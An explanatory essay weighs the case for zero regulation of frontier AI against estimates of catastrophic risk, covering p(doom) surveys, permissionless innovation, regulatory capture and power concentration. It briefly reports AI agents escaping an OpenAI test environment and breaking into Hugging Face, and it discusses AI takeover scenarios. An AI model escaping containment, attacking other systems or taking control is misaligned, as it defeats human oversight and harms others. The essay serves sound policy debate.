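# Zero regulation of advanced AI and belief in catastrophic risk

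## What zero regulation means and how the risk is estimated

Zero regulation of advanced AI is the position that governments should pass no laws specifically for AI and should leave any harm it causes to the general law of contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), fraud and crime. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop them.

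The main argument for special laws on AI is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. This includes existential risk, the chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. AI developers had argued about such outcomes for decades before the wider public paid much attention in 2026. In July of that year, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) links both events to the new calls for regulation.

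### The range of policies

Zero regulation lies at one end of the range of policies on advanced AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, names the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as an advocate of zero regulation. Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that the state should let people build and sell new technology and restrict it only after someone has shown harm. Government would help industry write voluntary standards. It would also enforce existing laws, so a lender that used a frontier model to cheat its customers would still be committing fraud.

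Light-touch regulation adds a few narrow duties but leaves developers free to build and release what they like. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission first. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before the manufacturer may sell it. Winter and Bullock describe an AI version in which companies could develop only systems they had already proven safe.

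A pause stops development for a period or until some condition holds, while a ban has no end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains both. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and would ban the release of superintelligence, broadly defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities.

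Lawyers also distinguish rules by their timing. Ex ante rules set conditions that must be met before an activity begins, such as a license or a compulsory safety test. Ex post rules apply after harm, for example when a court orders a negligent company to pay damages. Zero regulation relies mainly on ex post rules, because most tort and criminal law works that way. But a new AI law would depart from zero regulation even if it were ex post. Crowell & Moring mention two such bills, which would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

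Most people described as opponents of AI regulation accept general law, and many would also accept a few narrow duties. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes "heavy-handed" bills but welcomes the prospect of "sensible, light-touch regulation". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, agreed with a state legislator and a privacy advocate at a Washington panel in December 2026 that AI needs more oversight, but that he wanted a consistent national standard.

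Someone who approves of light-touch rules in general may still oppose a particular bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a state bill. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is some evidence of resistance even to narrow duties, but the White House has also asked Congress for a single national standard and may have objected mainly to a state writing its own.

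### What p(doom) measures

People often express their view of the danger as a single number, p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses Wikipedia's definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" as a result of AI. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future. Someone who expects AI systems to take over and keep humans alive would give a low probability of extinction and a high probability of disempowerment.

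An estimate also needs a time period. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Amodei's figure is higher, but it is unclear whether he is more pessimistic than Hubinger, because "badly" may cover much more than extinction and his remark gives no time period.

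Finally, an estimate may or may not be conditional on someone building advanced AI. Suppose that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence by 2050. She also thinks that, if one does, there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone by that year, and she sees no other way for AI to cause extinction. If an interviewer asks how dangerous superintelligence would be, she answers 20%. If the interviewer asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2050, she has to multiply:

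P(extinction) = P(built) × P(extinction | built) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The vertical bar means "given that". Her answer is now 10%, although her beliefs are the same. A shorter period lowers it further. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and still a 20% chance of extinction by then if it arrives, her answer for 2035 is 4%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists institutional responses among the factors that strongly affect estimates. One person might say 10% because she expects governments to impose strict rules in time, but would say 30% if she expected none. Another might say 10% on the assumption that governments do nothing. Both give the same p(doom), so the number alone is a poor guide to what either thinks regulation could achieve.

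### Survey estimates

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers. One question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The question had no time limit and was not conditional on AI reaching any particular level.

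AI Impacts put the general question to researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports these figures and describes the sample. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading venues and got answers from about 10% of them; 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Because the response rate was so low, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in those venues. The answers also predate the incidents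 of 2026, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to them.

Surveys that word the question differently give different kinds of result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, from a 2023 survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 2023 survey that asked what would happen if AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The 38% is a share of respondents, not a probability of doom.

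The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the organizers asked the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of letting people give any number, and they asked it more than two years after the researchers were surveyed.

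Forecasters have given lower figures for extinction alone. Participants in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held earlier saw roughly a 3% chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the same article reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

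The two results do not conflict, because the panel defined catastrophe far more broadly. Its definition included more than one million deaths, but also losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause, so the 10% is not a p(doom). Unlike most surveys, the panel made its policy assumptions explicit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the experts estimated each risk under two scenarios, one of which assumed that organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. IDM reports that every estimate was lower under that assumption, though five stayed above 10%.

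*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. All of them are judgments about an unprecedented event, so there are no past cases to check them against. A median of 10% is therefore better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than that the probability is 10%.

### The apparent conflict

If a company planned an activity with a one in ten chance of killing everyone, most people would expect the government to stop it, or at least inspect it. Someone who accepts that estimate for AI and still wants no AI law appears to treat an enormous danger as trivial. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WPXI, that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". The rest of humanity has not agreed to take that risk. Many risk-governance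 frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, according to IDM. General law also looks like a weak substitute for AI law, because it mostly applies after harm has occurred, and extinction would leave no one to bring a claim.

Winter and Bullock suggest that support for a hands-off approach typically depends, at least tacitly, on doubts about how capable AI will become. People with those doubts can consistently oppose regulation because they estimate the risk to be low. Someone who has no such doubts and still opposes regulation is a harder case, but she does not strictly contradict herself, because her estimate is a forecast and her opposition is a judgment about what governments should do. To argue from her forecast that she should support regulation, a critic must also show that a law would reduce the danger and that the reduction would outweigh the law's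 drawbacks.

### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Several states have their own laws, including transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, while Colorado has repealed and replaced its broader law on algorithmic discrimination. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on safety audits. The European Union adopted a general law, the AI Act, in 2024, and Winter and Bullock note that its Code of Practice contains transparency and reporting requirements similar to those in California and New York. US federal law could change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and they plan a large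 number of AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Trump has pledged to veto Democratic legislation, although he also says that he is open to deals (Cyprus Mail, *Trump says Democrats facing veto power should work with him*, 2026). Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Two of the three speakers at the December panel that Keith covered doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

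## The view that the danger is too small or too uncertain to regulate

Many opponents of AI regulation see no conflict in their position because they do not believe the danger is high. Some think AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and others think nobody can estimate the probability well enough to justify a law.

Writers often combine the claim that the risk is low with the claim that it is unknown, but the two support inaction for different reasons. Someone who thinks the risk is low can weigh a law's benefits against its drawbacks, and may conclude that it would give up some of the gains from AI for very little extra safety. Someone who thinks the risk is unknown can't make that comparison, so she has to decide who should bear the burden of proof. Opponents of regulation put it on the people who want to restrict AI. It is also hard to hold both views at once, because calling the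 risk low means estimating it.

### Permissionless innovation

Both views draw on an older argument about technology in general. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer apply it to AI in *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They contrast permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, which allows the state to restrict an activity that might cause grave harm before anyone has proven that it does.

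O'Sullivan and Thierer argue that people can easily picture a new technology going wrong but struggle to picture benefits that don't exist yet, so a cautious regulator will tend to refuse too much. The public would also blame a regulator if a drug it approved killed many patients, but few people notice deaths that an unapproved drug would have prevented. O'Sullivan and Thierer give the example of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers that the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to approve in the 1980s. They estimate that the delay led to as many as 15,000 deaths.

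O'Sullivan and Thierer expect the same problem with driverless cars. They think driverless cars could cut US road deaths, which numbered about 40,000 in 2016, by up to 90%. They cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. These figures assume that driverless cars will be much safer than human drivers, which a safety regulator would want to check.

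The next step in the argument is that engineers discover many of a technology's faults, and how to fix them, only when people use it. A rule that keeps the technology off the market therefore also prevents engineers from learning how to make it safer. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) says that US regulation interrupted this learning for nuclear technology, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

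O'Sullivan and Thierer would rely on existing law to address harm, including product liability and the Federal Trade Commission's power to police unfair and deceptive practices. They would also wait for insurers and competitors to respond to problems. New laws come near the end of their list of recommendations, as "targeted, limited" measures for truly hard problems.

This argument is strong for most AI products. If a diagnostic tool misses tumors, the injured patients can sue, so the manufacturer has a reason to fix it. But O'Sullivan and Thierer make their claim only about "most AI applications", and they accept that "killer robots" or other existential threats might need control. Extending the argument to frontier models requires a further reason to think these models won't cause a catastrophe.

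### The claim that the risk is low

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, gives such a reason in *AI's Future*, published in Law & Liberty. He was responding to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license large AI projects. McGinnis admits that no existing law deals with an AI that escapes human command and then destroys or controls humanity, but he doubts that this will happen.

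McGinnis considers two kinds of dangerous AI. A malevolent AI would want to destroy or dominate people, but he sees no reason why it would. Humans desire power because they evolved, and a designed system need not share that desire, however intelligent it is. An indifferent AI would wipe people out by accident while pursuing some other task. McGinnis finds this idea even stranger, because a superintelligent system should understand the consequences of what it does.

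McGinnis's point about malevolence also weakens his case, because if intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring concern for people either. An AI might understand that humans would object to its plan and still carry it out if its training had given their objections no weight. McGinnis gives a reason to think that a takeover isn't inevitable, but he doesn't show that it is improbable.

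Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error. He reasoned that living things evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is code that people write, own and run, so it has no wants. But a system can do harm without wanting anything in the human sense. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed it whether or not they had desires. Andreessen also complained that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis, but his own prediction that AI will not kill everyone is no easier to test in advance.

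Politicians and commentators more often point to past false alarms. On September 14, 2026, after several AI executives had urged slower development, President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the "hoax" was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" (RTL Today, *I am the hoax buster*, 2026). In other posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, he claimed that the same people had earlier predicted that climate change would extinguish the world. This argument concerns the people giving the warnings and contains no evidence about AI. Climate change is also a poor example of a false alarm, because the scientific evidence supports it.

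Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson later offered a milder interpretation, telling reporters that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". On that interpretation, Trump was denying that extinction within a decade is certain, and even Evan Hubinger would agree with him.

Others argue more carefully from history. According to a 2025 commentary for the Cato Institute, doomsday fears have accompanied nearly every promising technology, and in every case the benefits dwarfed the harms. Marc Hyden, in R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), recalls predictions that the world would end in 2012. Thierer, in *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would end before the century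 was out unless a single world government controlled all major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived.

The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. It is weaker evidence that the probability is low, because any society that still exists will find that every past prediction of human extinction was wrong. Russell's example is also awkward for opponents of regulation, because governments signed treaties on nuclear weapons rather than leaving them to permissionless innovation. The world's arsenals fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. Thierer gives these figures himself, but adds that nobody can tell how much of the success is due to international efforts rather than the high cost of the weapons.

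### The claim that nobody can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give no weight to any of the published estimates of the risk. Their argument doesn't require them to show that the risk is low. They examine the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic and find that none works for extinction from AI.

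A forecaster can reason from past cases, as a car insurer does when it uses the accident records of similar drivers. But AI has never caused an extinction, and the nearest comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. A forecaster can also use a model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can do this because the relationship between size and frequency is physical, but no comparable model exists for technological progress and government.

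That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts' median was 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records in other fields was 0.38%.

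One might hope to settle the matter by trusting whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. Suppose that two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that both know every true probability. One reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. She is the worse forecaster, but they differ on only 1% of events, and there the difference in their scores is tiny. If her minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to expose her grows roughly as follows:

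- 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, or about 100 million forecasts when ε = 0.01
- 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, or about a trillion.

Both scores are standard measures of forecasting accuracy. The problem shrinks quickly as the exaggeration grows. With a minimum of 10%, the same formula gives about 10,000 forecasts under the logarithmic score, which a group of forecasters could make. But those forecasts would be about elections or wars, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting superintelligence.

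Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasters also have a reason to err upward when unsure, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimation too, but leave them out because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

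They argue that ignorance about the risk favors leaving AI alone because, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also warn against multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify almost any measure, including a complete halt to AI development. A 0.01% chance gives 800,000, so the policy would depend on a probability that nobody can defend.

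However, the public has not agreed to bear the risk either. Even if the state needs a good justification to restrict the company, the company may still need one to endanger the public. A reader who commented on the essay also objected that, if the risk is so uncertain, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to state confidently that restrictions on development are likely to increase it.

They do not recommend zero regulation. They write that governments should not "do nothing", but should reject restrictions on AI development, adopt policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and change their procedures so that they can respond faster to new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives more detail. It favors making society more resilient to AI accidents and misuse, and its suggestions include transparency requirements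 for developers of high-stakes systems, which would be light-touch regulation if made law.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen goes further, concluding from similar doubts that "we should take the plunge". He observes that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody foresaw where they would lead, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions of extinction, treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He argues that destruction sounds more convincing than it should because it is easy to describe, whereas nobody can describe in advance how a complicated society will adapt.

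Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he compares AI to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

Alexander then tries to find a version of Cowen's argument that works. Cowen may mean that things rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Alexander replies that the risk we assume depends on what we compare AI to. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species appeared about a dozen times in human evolution, and by his account each wiped out its predecessor, so that comparison suggests a risk near 100%.

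Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But that doesn't make extinction unlikely, because there is no reason to treat all the futures as equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list by dividing the harmless ones more finely. Alexander also considers the rule that a danger counts as zero until it is proven. He points to early 2020, when experts said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. They had no evidence because nobody had yet studied the question.

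Alexander is right that ignorance is not a reason to feel safe. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*, another reply, makes the same point: real uncertainty about safety should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic. Alexander's claim that a completely uncertain statement deserves a probability of 50% is weaker. That rule divides the possibilities into two equal parts, true and false, which is as arbitrary as dividing them into a hundred.

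He also passes over what may be Cowen's best argument. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replies that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. They may as well get the benefits, which could include help against other existential risks, and keep America's lead over China. This argument doesn't depend on uncertainty being safe, but it only rules out keeping the world as it was. Governments could accept that AI will arrive and still require companies to test it first, and the argument doesn't show that such a requirement would be worse than none.

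Cowen doesn't seem to be as agnostic as his essay suggests. In an interview quoted in *I've never been convinced that AI will rise up*, he rejects the idea that AI will destroy the world. According to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he complained on a podcast in 2023 that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom for the sake of an uncertain risk. But he has funded work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, so he does not treat the danger as zero.

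### When the first error is irreversible

The most serious problem for permissionless innovation is that it relies on trial and error, which works only if someone survives to learn from the error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error".

Thierer quotes this objection and replies that it doesn't automatically make precaution the right default. He notes that Bostrom himself thinks stopping technological development would require an end to almost all invention worldwide. He adds that restrictions could create new existential dangers by depriving society of technologies that protect it from other threats. He also doubts that governments could control AI, because code is easy to copy and people can do AI research on ordinary consumer hardware.

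These are good arguments against a worldwide ban but weaker ones against narrower rules. Bostrom himself proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and a compulsory safety test for frontier models would not end invention. The point about consumer hardware also applies poorly to frontier models, which only a few companies develop.

Thierer, who generally defends trial and error, also concedes that some precautionary regulation may be necessary against killer robots, because the danger is "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". A takeover by AI would clearly be irreversible and catastrophic, so his disagreement with Bostrom is largely over whether the danger is tangible enough yet.

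McGinnis argues instead for waiting. If the threat is distant, regulators can't know what will cause it. A detailed code would soon be out of date, and a vague standard would give officials so much discretion that investors would stay away. He thinks governments should write rules for existential risk only when the threat is closer, because people will probably know better by then which research is dangerous.

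This is a case for delay, not for permanent inaction, and it depends on how AI fails. If small failures come first, governments can learn from them and act before a large one, though someone still has to respond to the small failures. But if a system seems safe until it is powerful enough to take over, regulators may never have both enough knowledge and enough time to act.

### Whether 2026 changed anyone's mind

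Evidence of that kind appeared during the year. In the spring, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find security flaws extraordinarily quickly. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. But most writers who had opposed regulation on these grounds continued to do so.

James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth commentator, accepted in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) that Mythos had changed the political debate but denied that it had changed the right policy. In August, Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, said that "we should do nothing about AI" and wait for data on its actual effects, according to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026). In September, Thierer co-wrote R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*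 (2026), which attacks the Sanders and Casar bill. His opposition to a ban is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether he would now accept a lighter duty.

Cowen may have changed his position. Townhall lists him among the signatories of an open letter called "We Must Act Now", which raises the question of immediate guardrails. Townhall describes the letter as mostly about how powerful AI could become and how it might affect the economy, so his signature is not good evidence that he has become more worried about extinction.

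Trump's position has shifted more than once. He began his second term by removing constraints on AI, but by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026). In June he issued an executive order and a memorandum that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as a more cautious approach. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when asked in July about the escaped OpenAI agents, he said "We're looking at controls", but added that he did not want restrictions to put the United States behind China. Less than seven weeks later he called AI takeover a hoax and, as Truthout reports, claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By the end of September he had signed the voluntary accord on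 safety audits.

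## The view that regulation would increase the danger

Some people think AI could well kill or disempower humanity but oppose regulating it because they expect regulation to make that outcome more likely. Someone who puts the risk at 20% without a law and 25% with one has a good reason to oppose the law, but she needs to explain why it would raise the risk.

### Government incentives

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that AI companies put the world at risk, but he thinks this isn't enough to justify government involvement, because governments have bad incentives too. They are short-sighted, they compete violently with one another, and they favor small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense.

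Tabarrok expects governments to neglect the risk of human extinction, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country and after the next election. He is more worried about military competition. Restrictions on private developers wouldn't stop governments from building AI weapons or training large models themselves, perhaps with less skill at making them safe. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where states cracked down on civilian use while racing to build weapons.

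Tabarrok also doubts that safety advocates could control the resulting law. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the comments on Tabarrok's post that it ignored the actual case for regulation. Supporters of regulation know that governments often fail, but they think a world without regulation would be even more dangerous. Another reader pointed out that governments can work on AI whether or not they regulate it, and that stopping them would itself require a law. The claim that politicians will neglect the danger is also weaker if the danger is close, because a catastrophe within ten years, which Evan Hubinger considers quite possible,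 could kill the politicians and their voters.

A reader called cousin_it asked why anyone would entrust existential risk to companies, which care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that companies handle long-term costs better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn in the future. A farmer about to retire, for example, would get less for his farm if he exhausted the soil, whereas a politician about to leave office has no asset to sell. Cousin_it objected that this argument would also make democracy pointless, since it assumes that politicians follow only their own interests.

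The farm example also leaves out harm to other people. The price of a farm reflects the state of its own soil, but not the chemicals that run into a neighbor's well. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its next product has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The shareholders' expected financial loss is $100 billion, which a large enough profit could outweigh, and the share price doesn't reflect the harm to the other 8 billion people. Tabarrok himself says companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways. He is right that this doesn't show that government would improve them, but he also doesn't show that government would make them worse.

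### Regulatory capture

Tabarrok's point about organized groups comes from public choice theory, which assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as buyers and sellers do. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

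Stigler's main example was import quotas that raised what Americans paid for oil products by at least $5 billion a year. That came to about $25 a person, so few voters had a reason to study the issue, while the oil companies had much to gain from lobbying. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

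Stigler also explained why industries often prefer rules to cash. He estimated that a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the oil industry as the quotas, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new competitor. Technical rules, such as weight limits for trucks, can also keep competitors out. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

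The economist Bruce Yandle later used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe how such rules win public support. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the legal shops had to close. With AI, people who fear extinction might supply the public argument while large developers shape the details to keep out smaller rivals.

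Stigler probably overstated his case. Another article in ProMarket criticizes him for claiming that capture happens "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can improve safety overall and still favor large firms. Big drug companies, for example, can more easily afford the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration requires. Stigler also found cases where politics helped small firms. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8%.

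Regulatory capture would make an AI law unfair and expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a 2023 post, predicts that companies would pass off dangerous new models as small updates to avoid an expensive approval process, and compares this to the Boeing 737 MAX 8. A reader replied that aviation shows clear signs of capture and is still extremely safe. Other readers argued that even a clumsy law would slow AI development, which would help if speed is part of the problem.

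### How heavy regulation could backfire

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) tells four short fictional stories in which regulation makes AI more dangerous. The stories illustrate general patterns and are not meant as exact predictions. 1a3orn expects more than one of these patterns to occur if governments pass heavy regulation.

In one story, a safety researcher suspects that her company's new model has dangerous capabilities. Her manager tells her to work instead on its trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the model otherwise. Everyone knows that the rules are out of date, but nobody has changed them. Legislators could easily prioritize the wrong work, because safety researchers disagree about which work matters. But the argument depends on the company having a fixed number of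 safety staff. Regulation could lead it to employ more than it would without a law.

In another story, a regulator must approve large computing jobs. It repeatedly refuses a team that wants to study how models work internally, but approves applications from big AI companies and defense contractors. Officials regard those companies as national assets and have known them for years, and the application forms suit their work. The regulator therefore blocks safety research and barely restricts the most powerful developers.

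1a3orn also imagines that the United States closes its AI companies in a panic and bans people from connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, and China carries on. Within one to four years the world is back where it was before the ban, except that AI research is more spread out and happens in the countries that care least about safety, and the United States has lost influence. 1a3orn admits that this exact outcome is unlikely. The scenario also depends on other countries continuing after the United States stops.

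In the last story, a law requires a license to train any model above a certain size. This outlaws powerful open models, which anyone can download and modify, so everyone has to buy AI from a few large developers. Eventually three companies produce more than half of all goods manufactured in the United States and dictate policy to the government. The AI does what its owners want, but most people still lose control of their future.

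### Concentration of power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) develops the worry about concentration. Jeremy Howard, who writes for the AI education group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their developers. He argues that no developer can guarantee that people won't misuse a general-purpose model, just as no manufacturer can guarantee this for a computer. A regulator that wants a guarantee will therefore have to keep the model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

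The developer's staff would still have the full model and could use it to build better ones. States or criminals with enough money could steal it or train their own. Everyone else would fall further behind. Howard fears that a few groups could become more powerful than any state, and that only violence, if anything, could undo the imbalance.

This argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Howard says that if AI reaches a limit, licensing will be unnecessary but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, a licensing board will decide who may build it and could be the most powerful group in the world. Someone who fears advanced AI therefore has more reason to worry about who controls licensing.

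Howard would prefer to give everyone access to powerful models, so that experts in fields such as computer security and biology could use them to find and counter threats. This depends on defense keeping up with attack, which may not happen if one person can release an engineered virus faster than others can make a vaccine. Power may also become concentrated without regulation. Howard himself points out that Google's data, chips and data centers already give it a large advantage.

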